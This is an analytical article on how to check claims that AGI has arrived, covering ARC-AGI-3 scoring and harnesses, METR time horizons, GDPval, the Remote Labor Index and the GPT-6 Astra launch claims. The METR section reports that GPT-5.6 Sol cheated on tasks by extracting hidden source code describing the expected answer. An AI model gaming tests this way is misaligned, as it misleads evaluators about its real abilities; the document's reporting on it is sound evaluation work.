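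More determined players would probably have done better. Half of the unsuccessful attempts in the study lasted less than six minutes, and $5 is a small incentive to keep going. The secret games could also differ from the public ones. The launch paper describes the secret games as much harder for both people and AI, but according to ARC Prize's current testing policy, the public games are harder than those used to test companies' models.

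At launch, the baseline h was the second-lowest number of actions that any tester needed for the level. In April 2026 ARC Prize changed it to the median among people who completed the level, and it used the median when it tested GPT-6 Astra in September. One reason for the change was that luck affected scores in at least one level, where players had to make an early choice without enough information and a wrong guess ruled out the best score. ARC Prize also raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%, so that a player who did very well on most levels could make up for a poor one.

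ARC Prize says the changes added only about half a percentage point to scores. But AI scores were close to zero at the time, and the choice of baseline matters far more for a model that plays about as well as people. If the second-best person needs 30 actions for a level and the median person needs 45, a model that takes 45 actions scores 44% under the original rule and 100% under the new one.

The median also leaves out everyone who gave up. In the game that only two people completed, the baseline for the last level comes from those two. An AI that matches the baseline on every level therefore does much better than the typical tester, who would have failed many of the games, but not necessarily as well as the best tester.

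### One model, two scores

*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, reports that the best official score by July 2026 was 7.78%, for GPT-5.6 Sol. In September, ARC Prize published two scores for Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%. The main difference between the two test setups was what the model could remember.

With the standard harness, Astra keeps only the notes it writes for itself and loses the hidden reasoning behind each move. It made up a shorthand for these notes, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a planned series of changes to two coloured mechanisms. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, preserves the hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations, as OpenAI's own harness had done for Sol.

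The two published scores also come from different settings for how much the model reasons. A fairer comparison uses the same setting for both.

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

ARC Prize's policy is to run each test once, so the difference between 98.6% and 99.9% is probably luck. The difference between the columns is much too large to be luck. Astra did better at its lowest setting with the adapter than at any setting without it, which suggests that forgetting had mostly held it back, rather than a lack of thinking time.

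ARC Prize argues that a future AGI should be able to win with the standard harness, which also treats every company's model the same way. The adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, though, because the human testers could remember their earlier moves. They would presumably also have done worse if they had needed to rely entirely on their own notes. The standard score is still useful because a month-long project involves more information than a model can hold in its context, so the model will have to select what to write down.

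At launch the foundation refused, with good reason, to use any harness for its official scores. A team at Duke University had built one that raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another. *ARC-AGI-3* concluded that scores achieved with such software mostly reflect the ingenuity of the people who built it. Zeng and colleagues later reached about 99% on the public games by making models write each game's rules as a program and test it against what happened. ARC Prize has not verified that score, and the team used a stronger model to rerun games that had gone badly, then kept the better result. The objection to harnesses applies less to the Provider Adapter, which uses general memory features that OpenAI designed for long conversations and contains no advice about playing games.

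Astra's efficiency surprised the test's designers, who had expected even an AI that could finish the games to need much more trial and error than a person. In its run at the maximum setting with the adapter, Astra used an average of 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline. ARC Prize now describes leading models' results as nearly binary, meaning that a model either fails to understand a game or plays it about as efficiently as people do.

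People are still much cheaper. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game. ARC Prize paid its testers roughly $13 for each game they tried, plus the $5 bonus. If they completed 42% of the games, as they did in the public set, each completed game cost about $35. Astra would therefore do worse on a measure of learning efficiency that included money or computing power than on one that counts moves.

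By December the best scores had risen further, but they still depended heavily on the harness. Faisal reports the scores below but gives no adapter result for Claude.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Gemini's score nearly doubles with the adapter, so Astra's sensitivity to the harness is not unique to OpenAI's models. Much smaller systems can also do well if their designers solve the memory problem. Frieder's entry scored 75.6% on the contest's public leaderboard using an open model on a single graphics card. It keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable code, and consults them when its earlier reasoning is no longer available.

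### Why a perfect score does not prove AGI

When ARC Prize launched the games, it said that saturating the benchmark (scoring so high that it no longer distinguishes between systems) would not be "proof of achieving AGI". After Astra's result, the foundation called the model a major advance but repeated that it was not claiming AGI. The games have fixed rules and a definite way to win, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. Most of what people learn is less clear-cut. For example, a new teacher has to work out how to calm a class that reacts differently every day, and nobody can say exactly when the teacher has succeeded.

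Since the foundation's definition covers any skill that a person can learn, a failure should count for more than a success. A system that can't learn a simple game as efficiently as people do falls short of the definition, but learning one that efficiently meets only a small part of it. In practice, even the failures were hard to interpret. ARC Prize wrote when it published its human results in spring 2026, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." That July, OpenAI tripled its own models' scores by changing two settings, so the low scores had partly reflected the conditions of the test.

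The benchmark score also isn't adjusted for what a system learned before the test. Chollet's original definition takes prior knowledge into account, and the designers tried to make the comparison fair by using only ideas that small children have. But a model that has read about thousands of video games may be better at guessing the kinds of rules game designers invent. The human testers had presumably played games too, though far fewer than a model can read about. A company could also train a model on many games it made itself in the same format. ARC Prize deliberately made its secret games different from the public ones so that such training would help less, but outsiders generally can't inspect the training data to check whether this happened.

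The test does not measure long-term learning. Each game takes a person about 20 minutes at most, and nothing learned in one game is needed for the next, so a system that forgot everything as soon as a game ended could still score 100%. Astra could therefore have achieved its result even if it would score zero for storing long-term memories, as GPT-5 did in the profile by Hendrycks and colleagues. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026), which recorded people thinking aloud as they played the games, calls for new benchmarks that require cumulative learning and challenge players' usual assumptions.

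ARC Prize plans to release its fourth benchmark in early 2027. According to Faisal, it will test whether AI can come up with new ideas instead of applying known ones. That will be harder to score than a game, since nobody can write down the right answer in advance. Cumulative learning would be easier to test with the existing format. Evaluators could give a model and a group of people one new game a day for a month, with later games relying on rules from earlier ones, and compare how many actions each needs by the end. This would test fast learning and lasting memory together, but it would cost far more than the first study because the people would have to come back thirty times.

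## Tests of paid work: task length, quality and reliability

An AI could win every game in ARC Prize's collection and still be unable to keep a company's accounts. In 2005 Nils Nilsson, an early leader of AI research, proposed an employment test for human-level AI, which machines would pass if they could do the jobs that people do for pay. He suggested measuring progress by the share of those jobs that machines could do acceptably. The employment test is the last of the four that Muehlhauser compared.

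In *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (2011), Adams, Arel, Bach and colleagues adopted Nilsson's idea as a practical goal for AGI research. They quote his claim that human-level AI would mean that most paid tasks "could be automated", which does not mean that anyone would automate them. Whether people still do a job is a poor guide to whether machines can do it. Many buildings kept employing lift operators for decades after lifts could run without them. Refrigerators put ice deliverers out of work, although no machine could deliver ice. Laws and customers' preferences can also keep people in jobs that machines could do.

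Nilsson also wanted general-purpose systems that could learn any of thousands of jobs, instead of a special program for each. The hypothetical Clerk would do the jobs, but it would not be the kind of system he had in mind because its makers train it separately for every occupation.

Running the employment test in full would take thousands of trial hires, so researchers use proxies. METR measures the length of tasks that AI can complete. In OpenAI's GDPval, experts compare AI's work with a professional's. In the Remote Labor Index, graders decide whether a client would accept the AI's work.

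### How METR measures task length

METR first times professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as they do the tasks. It hires people with about five years' experience on average, and generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the length of most tasks is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If three people succeed in one, two and four hours, the task counts as two hours long.

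METR then runs the AI six times on each task, checks the runs for cheating and fits a curve to the results. The curve has the form

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where p is the AI's chance of success on a task that takes people time t. When t equals h, the chance is exactly 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The number b controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 80% and solving for t gives the 80% time horizon, which is h divided by 4^(1/b).

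A two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI can work alone, as people often assume. Agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A model also can't reach a long horizon by doing many short tasks. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could each solve one.

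The people whom METR times are also new to each task, so a two-hour task is roughly one that a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need much less time.

### The figures for 2026

Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and their colleagues introduced the measure in March 2025, when leading models had a 50% horizon of around 50 minutes. The horizon had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. By January 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 held the record at about five hours. That month, Cotra (2026) guessed in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the record would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of exceeding about 40 hours. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours.

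In November Kinniment and colleagues published results from METR's longer set of tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, presumably at the usual 50% success rate. It gives a doubling time of 3.6 months, at which the horizon grows tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the old rate.

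The figures for individual models are much less certain than the trend. The table gives METR's estimates for two models with 95% confidence intervals, which show how far off each estimate could be because of the limited number of tasks.

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, counting cheating as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
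| GPT-5.6 Sol, leaving out runs with cheating | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, counting cheating as success | Over 270 hours | – |

METR (2026) detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR normally counts such runs as failures, as an employer would count a program that only appears to work. But Sol might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had found no way to cheat, so the resulting estimate of 11.3 hours could be too low. Leaving out these runs removes all the data for several long tasks and raises the estimate's upper limit to more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three estimates robust.

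### From 12 hours to 70 minutes

In September Huxiu reported that Astra could work independently for 12 hours at a 50% success rate but only 70 minutes at 80%. METR's published figures do not support this. METR's list of horizons did not include Astra on 2 September, the day before its launch, and the estimate reported in November is more than three times the 12 hours Huxiu gave. Twelve hours is METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.6, so Huxiu probably attached an older model's results to Astra. Huxiu also made the common mistake of treating the horizon as the time a model can work alone.

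A gap of that size is plausible, though. METR's original figures for Claude Opus 4.5 were 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%, which makes b about 0.6. With the same b, a 12-hour horizon at 50% would correspond to about 70 minutes at 80%, five minutes at 95% and 20 seconds at 99%. The last two figures are extrapolations. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result.

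The gap's effect on an employer depends on how long the work takes to check. Suppose that ten tasks would each take an employee 70 minutes, and that AI gets eight of them right. If each check takes 15 minutes, the employee spends 290 minutes (150 checking and 140 redoing the two failures) instead of 700. Now suppose that the ten tasks would each take 12 hours, and that AI gets five right. If each check takes three hours, the total is 90 hours instead of 120. If each check takes six hours, the total is still 120, so the employer saves nothing even if the AI is free.

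Without checks, a fifth of the 70-minute tasks would be delivered with errors. But the failures may be concentrated in certain tasks, as in the office tests by Li and colleagues. In METR's tests, a version of GPT-5 with a horizon of a little over two hours always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A curve can therefore be shallow because the time a task takes people is a poor guide to whether an AI can do it, rather than because the AI is erratic.

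### Why the longest tasks are hard to measure

METR's earlier set had 228 tasks, 31 of which would take a person eight hours or more. METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of those 31 and used estimates for the rest. Timing people on long tasks is expensive because five attempts at a 40-hour task require 200 hours of skilled work, and some of those attempts may fail.

There were also few tasks left that the models couldn't do. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. When a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, its curve crosses 50% at a length with few or no tasks, and a small change in the analysis can move that point a long way. When METR corrected a statistical mistake in March, recent models' horizons fell by up to 20%, while earlier models' changed less (METR, 2026). In May, METR added a warning that measurements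 above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks. The November set has longer tasks, but people's times on many of them are again estimates.

In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated METR's results to allow for uncertainty in how long tasks take people. METR averages only successful attempts, which makes tasks look shorter than they are for people in general. Accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time never moved by more than 10%, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount leaves the growth rate unchanged. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which might affect the growth rate.

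Doublings of an AI's time horizon may not all represent the same amount of progress, even if they are measured perfectly. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them two minutes, but that at most other lengths difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time people take. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

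Nearly all these tasks involve software, and horizons for other work can be very different. METR (2026) found that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer by sight. It estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

OpenAI released GDPval in September 2025 to test AI on a much wider range of work. Experienced professionals in 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and engineers, wrote tasks based on their own jobs, such as drafting a legal brief or a care plan. The Remote Labor Index, released the following month by the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, uses projects that freelancers had completed for pay. The projects include product animations, architectural drawings and video games.

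| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 1,320 tasks | 240 projects |
| Average time for a person | 7 hours | About 29 hours |
| Scoring | Experts see an AI's work and a professional's without knowing which is which, and choose the better one or call a tie | Graders decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's |
| Result | GPT-5.2 won or tied about 71% of comparisons (December 2025) | The best agent, Manus, completed 2.5% of projects (October 2025) |

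Both results are old for this field. OpenAI published no GDPval score for Astra, according to an October article in EconoTimes (2026) about the model's ARC-AGI-3 results. The best agent on the Remote Labor Index completed only six of 240 projects, but it predates almost every model discussed here, and current models can probably complete considerably more.

Still, the two results came from systems released within months of each other, too short a time for progress to explain the difference between 71% and 2.5%. Part of the difference comes from the kind of work tested. GDPval mostly calls for documents, spreadsheets and slides, which language models can write directly or produce with code. Many of the freelance projects require looking closely at images, three-dimensional models or videos, which language models do much less well.

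The projects are also longer, but length is not always a good guide to difficulty. METR notes that when OpenAI tested models on freelance programming jobs, a job's price did not predict whether a model would succeed, even though price should roughly reflect the hours a job takes.

The scoring rules differ even more. An expert comparing two reports can prefer the AI's despite a mistake in it, if the professional's is worse. A client who ordered an animation with sound will reject a beautiful silent one. Suppose a project has five parts and AI matches the freelancer on each part half the time, independently. The AI is then at parity on single parts but matches the freelancer on all five in only about 3% of projects.

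A high rate of wins and ties can also make the AI's work look better than it is. An AI that won 25% of comparisons, tied 40% and lost 35% would have a rate of 65%, even though experts preferred the professional's work more often than the AI's. Researchers could find out how much of the disagreement comes from scoring by also asking GDPval's experts whether they would send each piece of work to a client as it stands.

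OpenAI's charter uses the phrase "economically valuable work", which covers both kinds of task. A claim that AI outperforms people at most of this work could therefore look nearly true on one test and clearly false on the other.

### Parity with experts, but little economic effect

In February 2026, Epoch AI argued that GDPval should have been the best early warning of job automation, because hundreds of experts had worked to make its tasks realistic. GPT-5.2 had matched the professionals and Claude Opus 4.6 had probably done better, yet AI's effects on the economy remained muted. Epoch attributed this gap to a problem common to benchmarks. Researchers need tests they can run quickly and often, so they choose tidy tasks with clear endings and leave out the vague requests and loose ends that fill real work.

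This diagnosis doesn't entirely fit GDPval, whose main results come from human experts, not an automatic grader. The timing also weakens the argument, because GPT-5.2 was about two months old. Few companies can reorganise a department that quickly, let alone on a scale that shows up in national statistics.

Epoch recommended that people give AI their own work instead. Besides the website and the copying task, its researcher asked Claude Opus 4.5 to write an article on how well people had forecast AI progress, which the researcher had already published. The first draft left out some of the survey's questions. After two rounds of feedback totalling about forty comments, the draft still had so many small errors that the researcher would rather have started again.

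Epoch repeated the exercise in November with much stronger models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. Two of the six lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, which combines results from many benchmarks, so high scores evidently still don't guarantee work an employer would accept. However, Epoch is one small research group, and its work is hardly typical of the economy.

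AI may already be having economic effects that aggregate figures don't show. Huxiu cites a European Central Bank survey in which companies that used AI heavily were more likely to be adding staff. Huxiu also reports that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than expected. Both findings could be true if companies were expanding while hiring fewer beginners.

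### Missing context, slow adoption or unreliability

There are three plausible reasons why good results on GDPval might not lead to large economic effects. If AI can do the jobs but companies are slow to use it, it still passes Nilsson's test, because he asked only what machines could do. It doesn't pass if it fails when the job isn't neatly described, or if it makes too many mistakes for anyone to rely on it.

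Test tasks leave out much of the background knowledge that a worker needs. They come with complete instructions and the right files, whereas an accountant may have to remember that one client always sends last year's form. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their success rates were substantially lower when people judged the work as a whole than when it was checked automatically. Epoch's researcher thought Claude's article suffered partly because the model had too little information about their preferences, although the forty comments should have helped.

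Slow adoption can't explain why models failed at Epoch, where researchers gave them the work directly and wanted to see what they could do. It was a good explanation in February, though, and it probably still accounts for much of the delay in the wider economy. A hospital, for example, can't replace its record-keeping system in a few months, and its lawyers will want to know who is liable for a mistake.

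It also can't easily explain results from OpenAI and Google, which have both the skill and the motive to use their own models. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on METR's horizons with figures the two companies published about real work done internally. At an 80% success rate, the METR-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A 33-fold gap would reduce a ten-hour estimate to about 18 minutes. Naam got the METR-based estimates by converting scores on Epoch's index, so they are not METR's own measurements, and the companies may have defined success more strictly.

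Unreliability matters most when a mistake is serious and hard to spot. Epoch's researcher watched an agent preparing an article for publication hover its cursor over the button that would have sent the text, with made-up footnotes, to more than ten thousand subscribers. An average score such as GDPval's gives little information about how bad the worst results are. If one report in fifty contains an invented figure that could ruin a client, someone has to read all fifty, which removes much of the saving.

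An observer can't easily tell missing context from unreliability. An agent that lacks information about the client with the wrong form will seem to fail at random, although it would succeed every time with that information. On present evidence, these two problems together explain the failures at Epoch better than slow adoption does, but slow adoption better explains why national statistics had barely moved by February.

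National statistics can't separate the three explanations, because all of them predict high test scores and little change in productivity. A large company could learn more by using one model, without upgrades, in the same department for a year. For a random half of the tasks, the model would get only a written brief and the attached files. For the rest, it would also get the department's past work and messages, and a colleague who answered its questions. If missing context is the main obstacle, the model should succeed far more often on the tasks with the extra help.

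The company would also track how much time it saved each month. If the savings kept growing while the model and its success rate stayed the same, the staff would be learning to organise their work around it, as the slow-adoption explanation predicts. To test for unreliability, the company would compare tasks that the model completes equally often but that take different amounts of time to check. If it saved time on code that a good set of tests can check, but not on contracts that a lawyer has to reread line by line, that would suggest that the time needed to catch mistakes was limiting AI's usefulness.

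## Checking a claim that AGI has arrived: GPT-6 Astra in September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, closed a briefing for reporters that day by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, posted that AGI had arrived. Outsiders had already begun to test Astra, so there was evidence to check these claims against, but it was harder to work out what the two men meant.

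### What Brockman, Huang and Altman said

Brockman hedged more than the headlines suggested. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026), citing a report in The New Stack, quotes him calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and saying it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, he described AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Fortune (2026) reports that he had once expected a single big moment, but now thought that AGI had come in bits and pieces and that it was "reasonable" to call Astra the first.

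Brockman was less cautious about his own opinion. AGI Society quotes him as saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there." It attributes this to an interview, but the sentence does not appear in the transcript, Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. In that interview, recorded before the launch, he said that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold". According to Axios, he believed that OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, took him to mean that Astra was AGI.

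Huang was blunter, writing that AGI had arrived and that getting from ChatGPT to Astra had taken only four years, according to *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (吴, 2026). He also praised the Nvidia computers behind the model. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026) reports that Astra's training used more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, with 400,000 more on the way. Huang had already said on a podcast in March that he thought AGI had been achieved, citing the popularity of AI agents as evidence, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. If AGI existed in March, it did not arrive in September. Huang has a reason to exaggerate because his company sells the chips, but that doesn't make him wrong.

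Shortly before the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age. He still thought it was "sort of" here, or "close, at least", and that announcing its arrival would have no significance.

"Welcome to the AGI era" is also a different claim from "Astra is AGI", and it leaves more room for interpretation. As 吴 points out, "Astra is AGI" is a technical conclusion that needs a definition and a test. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, reads Brockman's words as a claim about history. The first smartphone began the smartphone era even though it lacked many features of today's phones.

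Brockman predicted that anyone looking back in a couple of years would date the creation of AGI to "about this time". To check this, a pollster could ask a few thousand AI researchers in September 2028 whether AGI exists and, if so, when it began. If most of them answered "2026", Brockman's prediction would be right. But the poll would show what researchers had come to call AGI, not what Astra could do.

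### What the claims left out

A claim about AI becomes checkable once it fixes eight things. Brockman and Huang roughly fixed two, the system and the date.

| Item | What they specified | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| System | GPT-6 Astra | Which settings, and whether OpenAI's unreleased models count |
| Task | Brockman stressed using a computer | Which computer tasks, and whether other work matters |
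| People | Nothing | Whether to compare Astra with typical adults, trained workers or leading experts |
| Help and tools | Nothing | Which harness, though the choice moved one of Astra's scores from 62.7% to 99.9% |
| Time and money | Nothing | Whether AI may cost more than a person |
| Success rate | Nothing | Whether a task counts if Astra manages it half the time |
| Date | Early September 2026 | Whether an earlier model had already qualified |
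| Judge | Brockman left it to each user | What happens when users disagree |

The published scores for GPT-6 Astra may not all describe the same system. OpenAI reports the best score at any level of reasoning effort, so a customer who picks one setting may not get all of those scores. OpenAI also warns that the versions it tested may behave slightly differently from the one in ChatGPT.

The definition in OpenAI's charter, about outperforming people at most economically valuable work, could fill the gaps like this:

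An independent group draws 500 tasks at random from paid computer work, in proportion to the hours people spend on it. The version of GPT-6 Astra sold to customers attempts each task once, without human help and for no more than a worker would charge. People with three years' experience in the job do the same tasks. Clients choose the better result without knowing whether Astra or a person produced it. The claim is true if clients prefer Astra's work on more than 250 tasks by 31 December 2026.

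Nobody appears to have run such a trial. OpenAI's GDPval is similar in design, but the company published no GDPval score for Astra. The wording also reflects some arbitrary choices, which are explicit enough for readers to dispute. It leaves out plumbing and nursing, and it measures "most" work by hours instead of wages.

Google DeepMind had proposed another way to fill the gaps in March 2026. 吴 describes its framework, which splits intelligence into ten abilities, including attention, learning and social cognition. Testers give unpublished questions to the model and to a representative sample of people, then report where the model falls among the human scores. That would have fixed the tasks and the comparison group in advance. But DeepMind found the existing tests weak for five of the ten abilities and offered $200,000 in prizes for better ones. OpenAI's launch results include no profile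 of this kind.

### What Astra scored

OpenAI published dozens of benchmark scores for GPT-6 Astra. The table compares some of them with the scores of OpenAI's previous model and the best Claude model that OpenAI listed.

| Benchmark | What it measures | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Best Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Extremely hard mathematics | 97.6% | 83.0% | 87.8% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Long computer tasks, with partial credit | 72.6% | 65.7% | 70.2% |
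| Agents' Last Exam | Complex professional tasks | 59.3% | 53.6% | 55.5% |
| AutomationBench | Office workflows | 41.4% | 18.1% | 31.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard academic questions, with tools | 57.2% | – | 65.0% |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A combination of many benchmarks | 61.2 | 60.9 | 65.7 |

吴 concludes from the first four scores that Astra rivals people when a task has clear rules and a checkable answer, but often fails when the process is long and the goal is vague. This is plausible and fits other evidence, but the scores can't establish it because OpenAI lists no human baselines beside them. They better support a comparison with Astra's predecessor, Sol. Astra improved most on office workflows, where it more than doubled Sol's score, though this was its lowest score of the four.

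The last two rows count against the claim that AGI arrived with this particular model. TechSpot noted that Astra trailed several Claude models on both, including Claude Fable 5, which had been out since June and scored 62.1 on the index. If AGI were defined by a minimum score on that index, Fable 5 would have met any minimum that Astra met, and would have done so months earlier. Astra comes first only on narrower measures, such as mathematics, computer use and learning unfamiliar games.

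On 10 September, AGI Society, a body of AGI researchers, compared Astra with the tests that people have proposed since Turing. Its table includes the coffee test, the robot student, Nilsson's employment test, the ten tasks on which Marcus and Brundage bet, and the Lovelace Test. To pass the Lovelace Test, a machine must create something that its designers cannot explain from the way they built it. The table's only evidence for the Lovelace and Turing tests comes from earlier GPT models. AGI Society found that nobody had tested Astra directly on several of the proposed parts of general intelligence, and that researchers have no generally accepted test for general intelligence as a whole.

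The comparison also covers a mathematical result that was easy to credit to Astra by mistake. Within days of the launch, OpenAI disclosed a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations for flowing liquids always have smooth solutions. A stronger internal model found the proof. Astra put it into a form that a computer could check, and verified it. The formal version is therefore evidence of what Astra can do but, as AGI Society points out, the discovery is not.

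An unreleased internal model could make Brockman right if he meant that OpenAI had reached AGI, as Axios reports, but not if he meant that Astra itself was AGI. The Navier–Stokes proof and Astra's game scores come from different systems, so together they aren't evidence that any single system has both abilities.

### A verdict under each definition

The answer depends on the definition, but for most of them the evidence points clearly in one direction.

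| Definition | Main evidence about Astra | Verdict in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Matches a well-educated adult in ten mental abilities | Near-perfect mathematics, but 27.5% when counting things in pictures; nobody has published a full profile | Almost certainly not met, since it requires full marks in all ten |
| Outperforms people at most economically valuable work | 41.4% on office workflows and 59.3% on professional tasks; no direct comparison with workers | Not shown, and probably false |
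| Learns any skill as efficiently as people | Fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels in unfamiliar games | Met for short games, unknown for most skills |
| Changes the world as much as the industrial revolution | The model had been on sale for days | Not met |

No model could satisfy the last definition on the day of its release, because the definition depends on what people do with the model afterwards. A launch-day announcement that a model meets it is therefore a forecast.

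Much of the argument over the first definition is about long-term memory, where GPT-5 had scored zero. OpenAI gave Astra an experimental feature that keeps notes during long coding sessions and can search earlier work for details the notes lack. Brockman told Stratechery that it doesn't matter whether a system stores memories in the model itself or on a scratchpad, as long as it can learn from you and adapt to your needs. That seems right in principle, since people with poor memories can still do skilled work if they keep good notes. But notes help only if they include the right things, and Astra's large gain from software that preserved its hidden reasoning suggests that its own notes left out a lot.

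Fortune paraphrased the charter's definition of AGI as doing "all" economically valuable work "as well as or better than" people. The charter requires AI to outperform people, not just match them, but only at "most" such work. Astra seems to fall short of both versions, though a future model could easily meet only one of them.

Astra meets some looser definitions of AGI, but its predecessors also meet most of those. Musser writes that by some older definitions AI reached AGI several years ago, and Agüera y Arcas said the chatbots of 2023 had reached it. AGI arrived in September 2026 only if the definition sets a threshold that Astra passed and every earlier model missed. Efficient learning in unfamiliar games is one such threshold, which is probably why people talked about that result so much.

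### The case for the claim

Brockman's argument was about computer use, and it is a better argument than any single score. He told Stratechery that for about two years, AI could work only with programs that had a specially written connector, and many programs had no way to connect one. A model that reads the screen and uses a mouse and keyboard can in principle operate any program that a person can. OpenAI had wanted to build such a system since 2015. By this reasoning, Astra's range now covers nearly everything people do at a desk, rather than only the programs its developers thought to connect.

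Astra's results cover a wide range of tasks. OpenAI reports that it scored 0.84 out of 1 on a test of reading printed string quartets, where Sol had scored 0.19. Mathematicians had known that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie within 240 of each other, and Astra helped reduce that figure to 186. In security tests, it found and used two previously unknown software flaws. Axios reports that it can also lay out a circuit board and draft a tax return. A person who could do all this, and who learned new games faster than most people, would seem exceptionally intelligent.

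Listing things Astra does badly is a weak reply to the claim that it is AGI, because nobody is good at everything. Plenty of excellent mathematicians, for example, can't read music. A definition of AGI that allows no weaknesses describes something closer to superintelligence, and Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accuses independent critics of pushing the meaning of AGI in that direction.

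Forrester, a research company, can also claim to have written its criteria in advance. In August 2025 it defined AGI as software that pursues goals across different fields by learning new skills, collaborating, and building its own tools. It expected "competent" AGI, the lowest of four stages, between 2026 and 2030, and its analysts now say that Astra has reached that stage. They argue that Astra builds tools and learns within a single session, though it loses what it learned when the session ends. They call collaboration "the thin leg" because current models clarify goals unreliably and don't adapt to a colleague over months.

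Forrester wrote its criteria beforehand, which Brockman and Huang did not do, and this makes its verdict more credible than theirs. But the criteria are very lenient. A "competent" AGI needs to be effective only within a specific domain and under close supervision, which is hard to reconcile with the word "general". Forrester also says Astra "just barely" meets two of its three criteria. The tools that impressed Forrester's analysts come from a separate trial in which Astra could write and run code. In one maze game, Astra wrote a program to find paths, another for combat and a third to predict where the guards would walk. ARC Prize cautions that the results of that trial reflect the model and its tools together, and that the human testers had no such help.

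The case for Astra is strong on breadth and fast learning but weak on dependability. Astra can open any program, but it can't be relied on to finish the job there, and it scored 41.4% on office workflows.

### What the critics said

Marcus published his reaction on launch day and labelled it very tentative. He thought Astra looked like a genuine advance, but the key question was how robust its new abilities were. He expected "loads of problems" with open-ended tasks in the real world, and the best results in fields where a computer can check the answer. He also complained that OpenAI had given enthusiasts an early look at the model and sceptics none, which in his experience produces excitement that later fades. When Huang posted three days later, Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester.

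The part about checkable answers has held up well. The autumn's major successes were in mathematics, while leading models still fell short on Epoch AI's own work in November. His doubt about robustness is harder to assess, because testing it requires repeating tasks many times with small changes, and companies rarely publish such results when they launch a model.

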